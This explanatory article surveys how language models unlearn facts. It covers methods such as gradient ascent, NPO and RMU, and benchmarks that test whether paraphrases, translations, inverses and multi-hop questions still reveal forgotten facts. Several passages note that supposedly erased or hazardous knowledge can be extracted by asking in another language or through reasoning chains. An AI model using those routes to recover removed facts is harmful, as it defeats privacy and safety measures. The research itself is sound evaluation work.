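# Multi-hop and logical consistency when language models unlearn facts

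## What it means for a language model to unlearn a fact

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. With large language models, a person may invoke the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or its counterpart in California law, against a model that can recite their address. A publisher may object to a model that reproduces passages of a novel. A developer may want a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon. Retraining without the data in question would in principle meet all of these demands, but a full training run costs too much to repeat for every request, so researchers alter the existing model instead. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) describe their paper, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, as the first to try this on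 specific sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model.

Many unlearning requests target a fact rather than a particular passage, and facts are connected. If the record that a woman has a certain child is deleted but the records of her marriage and her husband's children remain, anyone can infer the deleted fact. Researchers disagree about how much related knowledge a model must also lose when it unlearns a fact.

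### Judging what a model knows

A database stores facts as separate entries that a user can look up and delete one at a time. A language model instead has numerical parameters, often billions of them, which training adjusts together to make the next token of a text easier to predict. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines knowledge by performance. It writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and counts a model as knowing the fact if the model can fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". In practice, each model ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens and was scored on how high it ranked the correct one. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) keeps the definition but replaces the blanks with ordinary questions, such as "Who is the CEO of Tesla?", which suit chat models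 better.

"The model knows that p" is shorthand for "the model gives the right answer when someone asks about p", so right and wrong answers are not equally strong evidence. Petroni and colleagues tested each relation with one hand-written sentence pattern. For some relations they found other patterns that worked better, and they concluded that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model knows. A right answer is decent evidence that the information is in the model, allowing for lucky guesses where a relation has few likely objects. A wrong answer shows only that this wording failed to bring the information out. This matters much more for claims that a model has forgotten a fact than for measurements of how much it has learned, because wrong answers are the only evidence of forgetting.

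How much a model appears to have forgotten also depends on the measure. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small chat model, Phi-3.5-Mini, to prefer "I don't know" on the facts it was to forget, while continuing ordinary training on other facts. The overlap between the model's written answers and the correct ones fell from 80.4 to 6.1 on a scale of 100, but the correct answer still ranked first among the model's predictions for 38.8% of the questions, down from 89.1%. Much of the apparent forgetting was a change in what the model wrote rather than a loss of the facts.

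A model that answers questions wrongly after unlearning may still hold the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which has 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They trained a simple classifier to pick out the right option from the unlearned model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The classifier did only slightly better than chance. This is stronger evidence of unlearning than wrong answers alone, though it is still limited to what one kind of classifier can find.

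A definition of forgetting also needs a threshold, which should be above zero because a model that never saw a text will still guess some of its words. Jang and colleagues score a target sequence by the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly and by how much of the real text the model reproduces when it continues from each point in the sequence. They call the sequence forgotten once both scores are no higher than the model's average scores on text outside its training data.

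### The forget set, the retain set and three methods

Every common unlearning method begins by dividing the data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard form, which splits the training data D into a forget set, the examples whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, which contains everything else. The aim is a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. A forget set may not correspond exactly to a target fact, because the same fact may occur in thousands of documents, and each document may contain dozens of other facts.

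In practice, researchers follow the definition loosely. Choi and colleagues train on a retain sample only as large as the forget set. To remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues use biology papers and code repositories as forget data and general encyclopedia text as retain data.

Gradient ascent is the oldest of the three methods. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error on a text through many small adjustments to the parameters, and gradient ascent reverses their sign to raise the error on the forget set. The process has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that it keeps adjusting the parameters about as strongly for an example after the model has stopped predicting it, and in language models they saw general ability collapse until the output was gibberish. Most users of the method therefore add a term that continues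 ordinary training on the retain set.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget example, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β/(1+r^β), a weight that equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as r falls, so that examples the model has already lost stop pulling on it.

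Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's activations rather than its output probabilities. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as training the model to move its activations on forget data towards a fixed random vector, while a second term keeps its activations on retain data close to those of the original model. Li and colleagues also describe a variant called CUT, which steers activations towards the difference between those for "You are a novice at" a topic and those for "You are an expert at" it. CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on their biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by 1.5 points.

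All three objectives are averages over forget examples, usually with an added term for retain examples. None has a term for facts that follow from the forget set or imply it. Because the retain set is defined as everything outside the forget set, it includes any related fact that was not listed for forgetting, and continued training on those facts may strengthen them.

### One target fact and its neighbours

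*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses fictitious people because real knowledge bases turned out to be patchy (one listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A), and because it is hard to find a prompt that reliably reveals whether a model holds a given real-world fact. Its dataset contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules of kinship. Wu, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on the facts until the models had memorized them, which established what each model knew before any unlearning began.

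Camila Flores and Wyatt Ross belong to this material. Suppose someone asks for the removal of the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child.

| Role | In the Flores family | Link to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target fact | (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) | |
| Restatement | (Wyatt Ross, mother, Camila Flores) | The same information from the child's side |
| Consequence | The answer to "What is the job of Camila Flores's child?" | Follows from the target together with Wyatt's job |
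| Supporting facts | (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) and (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) | Together they imply the target |

A restatement expresses the target fact in another form: a paraphrase, another name for the same person, a translation, or, as here, the inverse relation. The mother triple can stay if the request was about a particular string of words, but it must be removed if the request was about the information. Removing it then does no further harm, since anyone with a reason to keep it has the same reason to keep the target. Restatements overlap somewhat with facts that imply the target. One of the rules of Wu and colleagues derives "A's child is B" from "B's mother is A", so under their rules the target also follows from a surviving inverse. Deriving the mother triple from the target requires the extra information that Camila is a woman.

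A consequence is something that follows from the target fact together with other facts. Suppose the target fact is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, and the model also knows that Wyatt is a baker. "What is the job of Wyatt Ross?" is a single-hop question, because one stored fact answers it. "What is the job of Camila Flores's child?" is a multi-hop question, because answering it requires knowing both who the child is and what that child does. The unlearning request doesn't cover Wyatt's job, so the model should presumably still answer "baker" to the single-hop question. It is disputed whether the model should then fail the multi-hop question. A correct answer to the multi-hop question also reveals less than a restatement of the target fact would, because it shows only that Camila has a child who is a baker, which identifies Wyatt only to someone who can narrow down the bakers.

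Inference can also run from supporting facts to the target. Suppose the target is that Wyatt is Camila's child. Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, and a rule in the dataset says that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. (In real families the rule is only probable, since Wyatt might be the son of an earlier marriage.) A user could therefore work out the target from a model that has lost it but kept both facts. Preventing this would mean removing a true statement about Xavier to which nobody has objected. Removing either fact would block this derivation, since it needs both, but the original request doesn't indicate which one to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) also distinguishes the two cases by direction, reasoning forward from a changed premise to check consequences and backward from the target to find premises that could rebuild it.

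Someone can therefore hold, without contradiction, that the mother triple must go, that the question about the job may go either way, and that Xavier's marriage must stay. The main positions in the literature are these:

- Only the exact text has to become unpredictable, which is all that the criterion of Jang and colleagues covers.
- The model should answer as a model retrained without the forget set would answer, whatever that turns out to be, as Zhang and colleagues define the goal.
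- Every expression of the fact has to go, including aliases and equivalent descriptions, which *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests by substituting one name for another.
- Multi-hop questions that pass through the fact should fail as well, as Choi and colleagues expect, though they concede that there may be debate over how many hops should go.
- Enough supporting facts have to go that the target no longer follows from what is left, a condition that Wu and colleagues call deep unlearning.
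- Correlated information counts whether or not a strict rule connects it to the target, since, as Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue, facts presumed forgotten may persist through it.
- Related knowledge should come through undisturbed, so that *RippleBench* (2025) counts any unintended change to it as a ripple effect of the intervention.

*GONE* (2026) treats two-hop and three-hop chains built on the target fact as leaks that unlearning should remove, but its method also anchors correlated neighbouring facts to preserve them.

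## Paraphrases, aliases and inverses of the same fact

Restatements are more closely related to the target fact than any other knowledge. If a model no longer answers "Who is Camila Flores's child?" but still completes "The mother of Wyatt Ross is", Camila has gained very little from her unlearning request. It is hard to say exactly which sentences count as restatements, and harder still to find out whether a model has forgotten them.

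### When two sentences state the same fact

Under a strict definition, two sentences state the same fact if each follows from the other by the meanings of the words alone. Paraphrases pass this test, and so do translations of plain factual sentences. Inverses don't always pass. For example, "Wyatt's mother is Camila" follows from the target fact only if we also know that Camila is a woman. Hardly anyone would want the model to keep that sentence after unlearning, so the definition has to allow some background knowledge.

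The definition can't allow all background knowledge, though. Suppose Camila's marriage to Xavier counts as background. Ignoring stepchildren, "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and "Wyatt's mother is Camila" then each follow from the other. The definition would treat the first as a restatement of the second, and so include supporting facts that nobody objected to. One workable limit is to allow only background that involves only the people and things in the target fact. Camila's sex meets this condition, but her marriage doesn't, because it brings in a third person.

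*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. "Wyatt is a baker" doesn't determine the answer to "Who is a baker?", so a model that replies with someone else's name hasn't necessarily forgotten that Wyatt is one.

Two names for one person are harder to handle. Suppose Camila also publishes novels as C. F. Marlow, and a training document mentions Marlow's son, Wyatt Ross. That mention states the target fact, since the only background needed is that Marlow is Camila. But the philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out in the 1890s that someone can know something about the morning star without realizing it is also true of the evening star, even though they are the same planet. Similarly, a model that has never connected Camila's two names can't infer one statement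 from the other, so training it to forget the fact about Flores won't necessarily make it forget the fact about Marlow.

Whether this matters depends more on who is asking than on the model. A colleague who knows the pen name can get the deleted fact with one question, while a reader who doesn't know it learns something only about Marlow. Camila could have the second sentence removed too, but only by telling the developer who Marlow is. Tests that swap one name for another, such as those in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* and in research on knowledge editing, are easiest to interpret when the model connected the names before unlearning.

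Replacing a name with a description can change which facts a question depends on. By the limit above, "Where was Tesla's CEO born?" is not a paraphrase of "Where was Elon Musk born?", because it also depends on who runs Tesla, which could change while Musk's birthplace stayed the same. A test designer who counts it as a paraphrase will misread some results. A model that no longer knows who runs Tesla but still knows Musk's birthplace will fail the question, and the failure will look like thorough forgetting. It is safer to treat resolving the description as the first hop of a multi-hop question, although a model that has often seen the two phrases used interchangeably may not need a separate step to connect them.

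### What survives a change of wording

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) measured how far unlearning generalizes beyond the examples in the forget set. They widened the scope of an unlearning request to include four kinds of related question: rephrased questions, questions that refer to the subject differently, questions that need one step of reasoning, and questions that reverse the relation. Their benchmark, UGBench, tests thirteen existing unlearning methods on these questions. Unlearned models could still give the answer to rephrased questions, and their intermediate layers often still contained the target fact. The fact's presence in those layers suggests that some methods mostly change the last steps, where the model turns what it has computed into words.

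Gradient ascent makes a particular string less likely. To target the answer itself, Wang and colleagues propose PerMU, which simulates adversarial versions of the forget examples and uses them to lower the probability of all the tokens associated with the answer together. By their measurements, it makes models forget both the listed examples and the associated questions better than earlier methods.

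Some of the four kinds of question give stronger evidence of failed unlearning than others. A model that correctly answers the rephrased question has kept the target fact. One-step reasoning questions test a consequence of that fact, and some researchers would not count a correct answer to them as a failure. An average over all four would therefore mix clear failures with disputed ones.

How well a fact survives rewording depends partly on how the model learned it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) held the facts constant and varied only the training text. They used an extended version of the invented-family dataset, with 862 facts, and a second dataset of questions about 200 invented authors. Some models learned each fact from one sentence ("Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father"), while others learned it from several paraphrases.

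Even before any unlearning, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on single sentences from the family data gave the missing part of a fact an average probability of 0.95 in the training wording, but only 0.47 in an unseen wording. With paraphrases in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68. So a model can do badly on a reworded question because it never learned to recall the fact in other wordings. Unless the tester records scores on the reworded questions before unlearning, that weakness will look like successful forgetting.

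Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri ran unlearning on these models at many strengths and plotted how much of the target knowledge each version lost against how much other knowledge it kept. They summarized each curve as a score, where 0.5 means the model lost target and other knowledge at the same rate and a higher score means more selective forgetting. The questions used wordings that had appeared in neither training nor unlearning. Models trained on paraphrases did as well as or better than single-sentence models in 44 of 48 comparisons.

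The gains were modest. For gradient ascent on the exact training text, a small Gemma model went from 0.52 to 0.60. On the author data, a version of the score that does not correct for how well a model knew the facts to begin with barely moved. The exceptions were all on the corrected version, so some of the apparent advantage may come from differences in that initial knowledge. Still, the results suggest that a fact learned in several ways is easier to remove, when one might expect it to be harder. One plausible explanation is that paraphrases push the model to store the fact once, in a form that all the wordings share, so unlearning one wording damages the others.

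The wording of the forget set also matters. The exact training text seems the natural choice, and it fits the idea of deleting a record. The table gives the scores for models that learned each family fact from a single sentence. The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model.

| Model | Gradient ascent, exact training text | Gradient ascent, several new wordings | Task vector, exact training text | Task vector, several new wordings |
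|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Unlearning on several new wordings worked better than unlearning on the original text in all six cases, though results on the author data were mixed. This is decent evidence for unlearning on restatements of a fact as well as the passage where it occurred. Using restatements is also convenient, since a developer may be unable to find every passage that contains the fact.

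Real documents rarely give one fact per sentence, and unlearning works less well on text that mixes facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri trained models on short biographies that each combined many facts about one person, then tried to remove a random 100 of the 862 facts. Most scores on the family data fell to around 0.5, as unlearning destroyed the rest of each biography about as fast as the target. Scores rose when the researchers chose whole people to forget, so that each biography was meant to be removed or kept in full. They also rose, by 0.09 to 0.14, when the biographies listed the facts as separate sentences. The researchers suggest that developers rewrite likely targets as isolated statements before training. They argue against simply leaving those facts out, because people make removal requests after deployment and want different things. One celebrity may object to family details that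 another is happy to see kept.

All of these experiments add facts to a finished model by fine-tuning and remove them soon afterwards, using two fairly simple methods. Unlearning might work differently for facts that a model learned from thousands of pages during its original training.

### Asking in another language

Translation is the easiest way to reword a question, because it requires no knowledge of how the model works. In the largest test, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers taught a model facts in one of 174 languages, checked which other languages could be used to retrieve them, and then unlearned the facts in one language. Among all other pairs of question and answer languages, fewer than 20% showed as much forgetting as when both the question and the answer were in the unlearned language.

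Smaller studies found the same gap, but its size depended on the languages involved. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), forgetting often carried over between closely related languages and weakened across distant ones and across scripts, in three model families. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) describes unlearning as largely specific to one language, with lopsided exceptions. Unlearning in Farsi had a clear effect in Arabic, for example, but the reverse had hardly any. The most common setup, unlearning and testing in English, is therefore a poor guide to forgetting in other languages. According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), methods applied in English typically transfer little to other languages and behave inconsistently.

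Unlearning a fact in one language transfers only partly to others, which suggests that languages neither store facts entirely separately nor share a single store. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that helps to explain this. A model was fine-tuned in one language and questioned in another, and its answers improved a great deal when it was told to reply in the language of fine-tuning. It had evidently understood the question and found the fact, and had failed only to express the answer in the language of the question. The pairs of languages that gained most from this instruction also tended to be those between which unlearning transferred most, with a correlation of 0.50 (0.60 by rank). The correlation is moderate, so shared storage can account for only part of the pattern.

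If a model answers badly in Hindi after unlearning, it may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact but be unable to express it in Hindi. Testers can tell these apart simply by asking in Hindi for an answer in English, and an attacker could do the same to extract the fact.

### Inverses and the reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn the inverse, "B is A". They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and then asked who composed Abyssal Melodies. The models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models can easily reverse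 "A is B" when it is in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they learn in training.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) argues that the training objective is partly responsible, because predicting the next token trains a model to produce B after reading A but not A after reading B. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more data does not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order even in a very large collection of text. They trained on every string both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in blanks at random positions, are less affected by the curse because they sometimes have to recover the beginning of a sentence from its end.

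Later work also showed that models can sometimes recognize an inverse they cannot produce. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) returned to the invented celebrities and separated the facts that put the name first from those that put the description first. Models trained on name-first facts could answer the reversed question when it was multiple-choice, but failed when they had to produce the name unaided. Models trained on description-first facts failed either way. Models seem to rely heavily on names as the starting point for recall.

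A failed inverse question is therefore weak evidence of unlearning unless the tester knows how often the original model answered such questions correctly. If the original model could name only a third of the children when given the parent, and the unlearned model can name none, then two thirds of the failures have nothing to do with unlearning. A sound test would keep only the inverse questions that the original model answered correctly. It would also ask them in multiple-choice form, because a model that can pick Camila's name from a list still reveals whose child Wyatt is. The same caution applies to the relation-reversed questions in UGBench.

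Some models do know both directions, usually because the training data contained both, and may have learned "Camila's child is Wyatt" and "Wyatt's mother is Camila" as two nearly separate associations. Suppressing one should then have little effect on the other. So a careless test is most likely to overstate forgetting on inverses, and real leakage is also most likely to go unnoticed there if nobody tests them.

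### Where the requirement is still contested

The argument for removing restatements is that people usually ask for a fact to be removed because of what others could learn from it, and others can learn the same thing from a restatement without any reasoning. Removing a restatement takes away no other information, whereas removing a supporting fact does. Of the positions listed earlier, only the exact-text criterion of Jang and colleagues does not require removing restatements. Even people who think that consequences and supporting facts should stay can accept the removal of restatements.

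The strongest disagreement comes from requests to forget a document. *DUSK* (2026) is a benchmark in which documents marked for forgetting share some facts with documents marked for keeping. A method should erase only what is specific to the forget documents, so a paraphrase of a shared fact should survive. None of the nine methods tested did this well. They often removed the surface text, but either erased shared facts too or left behind content that should have been removed. This conflicts less with Wang and colleagues than it seems to, because DUSK never targets a fact that a retained document also states. But a forget set doesn't show whether the request was to remove a fact or a document's text. Given the same paragraph, a method that generalizes well to paraphrases would do what Camila wants if she asks for her child's name to be removed, but would remove too much for a publisher that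 wants only its prose gone.

People disagree about whether unlearning should carry over to translations for a similar reason. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) separates requests that should hold in every language from requests tied to one, and criticizes earlier studies for measuring transfer without asking which was wanted. For example, a publisher that owns only the German translation of a book has no claim to the English original, so forgetting that spread to English would be a fault. It is hard to think of a similar exception for Camila's address, which is equally private in any language.

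## Questions whose answers depend on the forgotten fact

Many researchers argue that when a model forgets a fact, it should also fail questions whose answers depend on that fact. For example, a model that can no longer name Camila Flores's child should not still answer "baker" when asked what the child does for a living.

### The requirement

Choi and colleagues define a chain as a sequence of triples in which the object of each triple is the subject of the next:

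$$\langle (s_1,r_1,o_1),\ (s_2,r_2,o_2),\ \dots,\ (s_n,r_n,o_n)\rangle \quad\text{with}\quad o_i=s_{i+1}$$

A multi-hop question gives a starting point and a series of relations, and asks for the end point. The question "What is the job of Camila Flores's child?" depends on two triples, (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) and (Wyatt Ross, job, baker). If the forget set contains either triple, the model should no longer be able to answer. In the researchers' example, Elon Musk asks a developer to remove his personal information. They expect the model to stop naming Tesla's CEO and to stop giving the CEO's birthplace.

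A correct answer reveals more about the forgotten fact when the forgotten link comes last in the chain. In the question about the child's job, the forgotten link comes first, and a correct answer rarely identifies Wyatt. But a correct answer to "Who is the child of Xavier Ross's wife?" names Wyatt, which gives the target fact to anyone who knows that Xavier married Camila. The case for requiring the model to fail is therefore much stronger when the forgotten link comes last.

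The requirement also needs a standard for failure. "Which continent is Tom Cruise's country in?" has few possible answers, so a model that has forgotten his country will still guess the right continent fairly often. A sensible standard is that the unlearned model should do no better than a model that knows every other link in the chain and has to guess the missing one. Researchers usually count any correct answer as evidence that the model kept the fact. On questions with few possible answers, this makes forgetting look less thorough than it is.

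### The first test

Choi and colleagues believe theirs was the first study of the problem. They used MQuAKE, an existing benchmark that tests whether an edit to one fact carries through to multi-hop questions. They dropped the edits and kept the original facts, which come from Wikidata, along with questions that each depend on two to four of those facts. They expected the model to fail any question that depended on a fact in the forget set. These questions depended on 2.3 facts on average, and usually only one of those was in the forget set.

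They also put every fact that appeared in more than two multi-hop questions into the retain set. The models therefore never had to forget the facts with the most consequences in the data, where the requirement is probably hardest to meet.

In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues unlearned 523 single-hop facts, or 5% of the total, from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini. Without continued training on retained facts, every method badly damaged both models. After gradient ascent, for example, Llama ranked the correct answer first for only 12.1% of the forgotten facts and 12.4% of the retained ones. The table therefore shows NPO combined with training on retained facts. Probing accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the model ranks the correct answer first. Recall measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output, on a scale of 0 to 100.

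| Model | Questions | Probing accuracy, before → after | Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single-hop, to forget | 99.2 → 66.8 | 58.1 → 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-hop, to forget | 98.1 → 90.0 | 29.2 → 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-hop, to retain | 98.3 → 95.4 | 28.0 → 34.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Single-hop, to forget | 89.1 → 36.6 | 80.4 → 39.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Multi-hop, to forget | 81.4 → 88.5 | 52.6 → 26.9 |
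| Phi-3.5-Mini | Multi-hop, to retain | 81.5 → 90.2 | 53.8 → 31.9 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods can remove single-hop facts but struggle to extend the effect to multi-hop questions. Their results support this, but less strongly than they first appear to. After unlearning, Llama still ranked the right answer first for two thirds of the facts it was supposed to forget, so probing accuracy on multi-hop questions would have fallen only to about 66% even if the model had failed every question that depended on a fact it had lost. Accuracy fell to 90.0%. Because accuracy on retained multi-hop questions also fell by about 3 points, only about 5 points of the drop appear to be selective forgetting.

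The gap is wider for Phi. By the same reasoning, perfect carry-over would have lowered its multi-hop probing accuracy to about 33%, but it rose to 88.5%. Accuracy on the retained chains rose slightly more, so unlearning did not strengthen the forgotten chains. Choi and colleagues suspect that Phi had too little earlier training on this material, so continued training on the retained facts may have helped it with multi-hop questions in general.

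Phi's recall roughly halved on the multi-hop questions it was meant to forget, but it fell nearly as much on those it was meant to retain. The drop was larger when the researchers trained Phi to prefer "I don't know" on forgotten facts. Recall then fell from 52.6 to 6.7 on the questions to forget and from 53.8 to 9.8 on those to retain, so Phi had mostly stopped answering multi-hop questions. Forgetting more facts didn't help either. When the researchers unlearned 10% of the facts from Llama with NPO, probing accuracy fell to 79.6% on the chains to forget and 84.1% on the chains to retain, which they attribute to a general loss of knowledge.

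Llama's recall was only 29.2 before unlearning, so it could rarely write out the answers it was supposed to lose. Yet it ranked the right answer first 98.1% of the time. Ranking an answer first may be much easier than working it out. One question asks which continent the sports team Castres Olympique's country of origin is on. The expected chain goes through France, but the original Llama model gave the United Kingdom and still arrived at Europe. A model that reaches the right answer through a wrong link can lose the correct link without its answer changing.

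### Refusing to answer

Choi and colleagues propose a remedy called MUNCH, short for multi-hop unlearning via uncertainty threshold. It leaves the unlearned model as it is and adds a check each time someone asks a question:

1. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, splits the question into single-hop subquestions. "What is the job of Camila Flores's child?" becomes "Who is Camila Flores's child?" and "What is the job of that person?"
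2. The original model, as it was before unlearning, answers the subquestions in order, with its earlier answers in view.
3. The unlearned model computes how improbable it finds each of these answers. Unlearning lowers the probability of forgotten answers, so it should find "Wyatt Ross" very improbable.
4. If any answer is more improbable than a set threshold, MUNCH replies "I don't know". Otherwise it returns the last answer. The researchers choose the threshold beforehand by comparing scores on forgotten facts with scores on retained ones.

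MUNCH also stores a list of the forgotten facts. A small search model compares each subquestion with the list, and if it finds a close match, MUNCH doesn't need to calculate the probability.

With MUNCH added to NPO, Llama's probing accuracy on the chains to forget fell from 90.0% to 7.4%, and Phi's fell from 88.5% to 10.8%. Accuracy on the retained chains also fell, from 95.4% to 86.2% for Llama and from 90.2% to 76.8% for Phi. The method works because it turns a problem unlearning handles badly into several it handles better. The model can still give Wyatt's job to someone who asks about Wyatt by name, so the method also makes the distinction the requirement calls for.

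MUNCH's main drawback is that it keeps the original model in use. If Camila asks for her child's name to be removed, the developer will still be running a model that can give the name and storing a list that contains it. This might be acceptable to a developer who offers the model only through its own interface and cares mainly about what users see. But it doesn't help someone who wants the data erased, and it offers no protection once the developer releases the model's parameters. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that MUNCH doesn't erase multi-hop knowledge, which a determined attacker might still extract. They chose this approach partly because they worry that training a model to lose multi-hop knowledge could be catastrophic if all knowledge is connected by some number of hops.

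### Tests that go beyond one kind of chain

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, turn the requirement into a formal test with two sides. Each question q maps to κ(q), the set of triples needed to answer it. Let κ_f be the set of all triples behind the questions in the forget set, and let M′(q) be 1 if the unlearned model answers q correctly and 0 otherwise. An unlearning method is superficial if some question q outside the forget set, which the model answered correctly before unlearning, satisfies

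$$\big(\kappa_f\cap\kappa(q)\neq\varnothing\ \wedge\ M'(q)=1\big)\ \vee\ \big(\kappa_f\cap\kappa(q)=\varnothing\ \wedge\ M'(q)=0\big)$$

This definition of superficial unlearning covers two kinds of failure. In the first, the model still answers questions that depend on a forgotten triple. For example, the method fails if the model has forgotten that Tom Cruise is from the United States but can still name his country's continent. The second is collateral damage to knowledge the model should have kept. The definition is broader than the usual meaning of the term, in which someone can still infer the target fact from what the model retains.

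Yang and colleagues test whether the model keeps other facts by asking questions that have the same answer as the target question but concern someone else. If the target is Cruise's country, for example, the model should still know that other Americans come from the United States. This catches models that have only learned to avoid saying "the United States". The benchmark covers 200 famous people and has 8,377 test questions, of which 1,714 are multi-hop and 4,671 are same-answer questions, according to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. In the published version of their paper, Yang and colleagues report that existing methods fail to ensure faithful unlearning.

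Their method, KLUE, does better in their experiments. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer to a target question, discounts neurons that make the answer more likely regardless of the question, and changes only the remaining ones. It trains only on target facts that the model hasn't yet forgotten.

The formal definition assumes that each question depends on exactly one set of triples, but people and models can often reach the same answer in several ways. For example, a model might associate Cruise with Hollywood, and Hollywood with North America, without using his nationality. The definition would still count a correct answer as a failure to forget.

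*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* widens the range of questions. It sorts them into six logical structures and scores each unlearning method by how much accuracy the model loses on each:

$$\text{forget quality}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model}}{\text{accuracy of the original model}}$$

The score is a percentage, where 100 means the model lost every correct answer and 0 means it lost none. The researchers used one language model to write the questions and another to judge the answers. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B under the task vector method and under attention shifting, which trains the model to give less weight to important words in the forget set. The citizenship examples come from the part of the benchmark built on MQuAKE, and the pen-name example was invented to match the Flores family. The other four are adapted from questions in the part built on the Harry Potter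 books.

| Structure | Example | Task vector | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop question | What was Louis Joseph's country of citizenship? | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Hypothetical syllogism (A leads to B and B to C, so A leads to C) | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | 63.5 | −16.3 |
| Modus ponens (if A then B; A; so B) | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Seeker, given what all Seekers do? | 52.7 | −54.8 |
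| Leibniz's law (x is y, so what is true of x is true of y) | Who is C. F. Marlow's child, if Marlow is Camila Flores? | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Conjunctive composition (find what two things share) | What do the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Disjunctive syllogism (A or B; not A; so B) | If the Minister isn't Scrimgeour, who is it? | 34.9 | 71.0 |
| Modus tollens (if A then B; not B; so not A) | If every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and X doesn't, what follows about X? | 27.6 | −43.9 |

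The task vector method scored 63.5 on ordinary chains but 27.6 on modus tollens. The researchers conclude that benchmarks limited to single-hop questions and chains can substantially overestimate forgetting. Disjunctive syllogism was also hard to suppress for gradient ascent, NPO and the task vector method on all three models tested.

Some of the variation probably comes from the questions. The modus tollens example states the rule and the exception, so anyone can conclude that X isn't a student of Dumbledore without having read the books. If many modus tollens questions are like this, a correct answer shows that the model can reason but is little evidence of what it remembers. The questions based on Leibniz's law have a different problem. They mostly test restatements of the fact, and few people dispute that a model should forget those too.

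A negative score means that the model answered more of these questions correctly after unlearning than before. Attention shifting scored −54.8 on modus ponens, so the number of correct answers rose by more than half. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, and unlearning can't have taught the model the facts it was trained to forget. The original model must have been failing many of these questions for another reason, such as the form of its answers, which training then changed. Positive scores may also reflect something other than forgotten facts. Attention shifting barely affected single-hop questions (5.8) but scored 72.5 on conjunctive composition. A model that still recalls nearly all of its target facts but can no longer say what two of them have in common has lost a skill, and the measure counts that loss as forgetting.

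In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, ordinary chains survived unlearning only slightly more often than single-hop facts. Across three models and six methods, forget quality was lower on chains than on single-hop questions in 10 of 18 comparisons and higher in 8. Choi and colleagues found a much stronger pattern, although both studies used Llama-3.1-8B. The studies differ in how they score answers and how they chose the strength of unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tuned each method separately for each model until it achieved meaningful forgetting without severely damaging the model.

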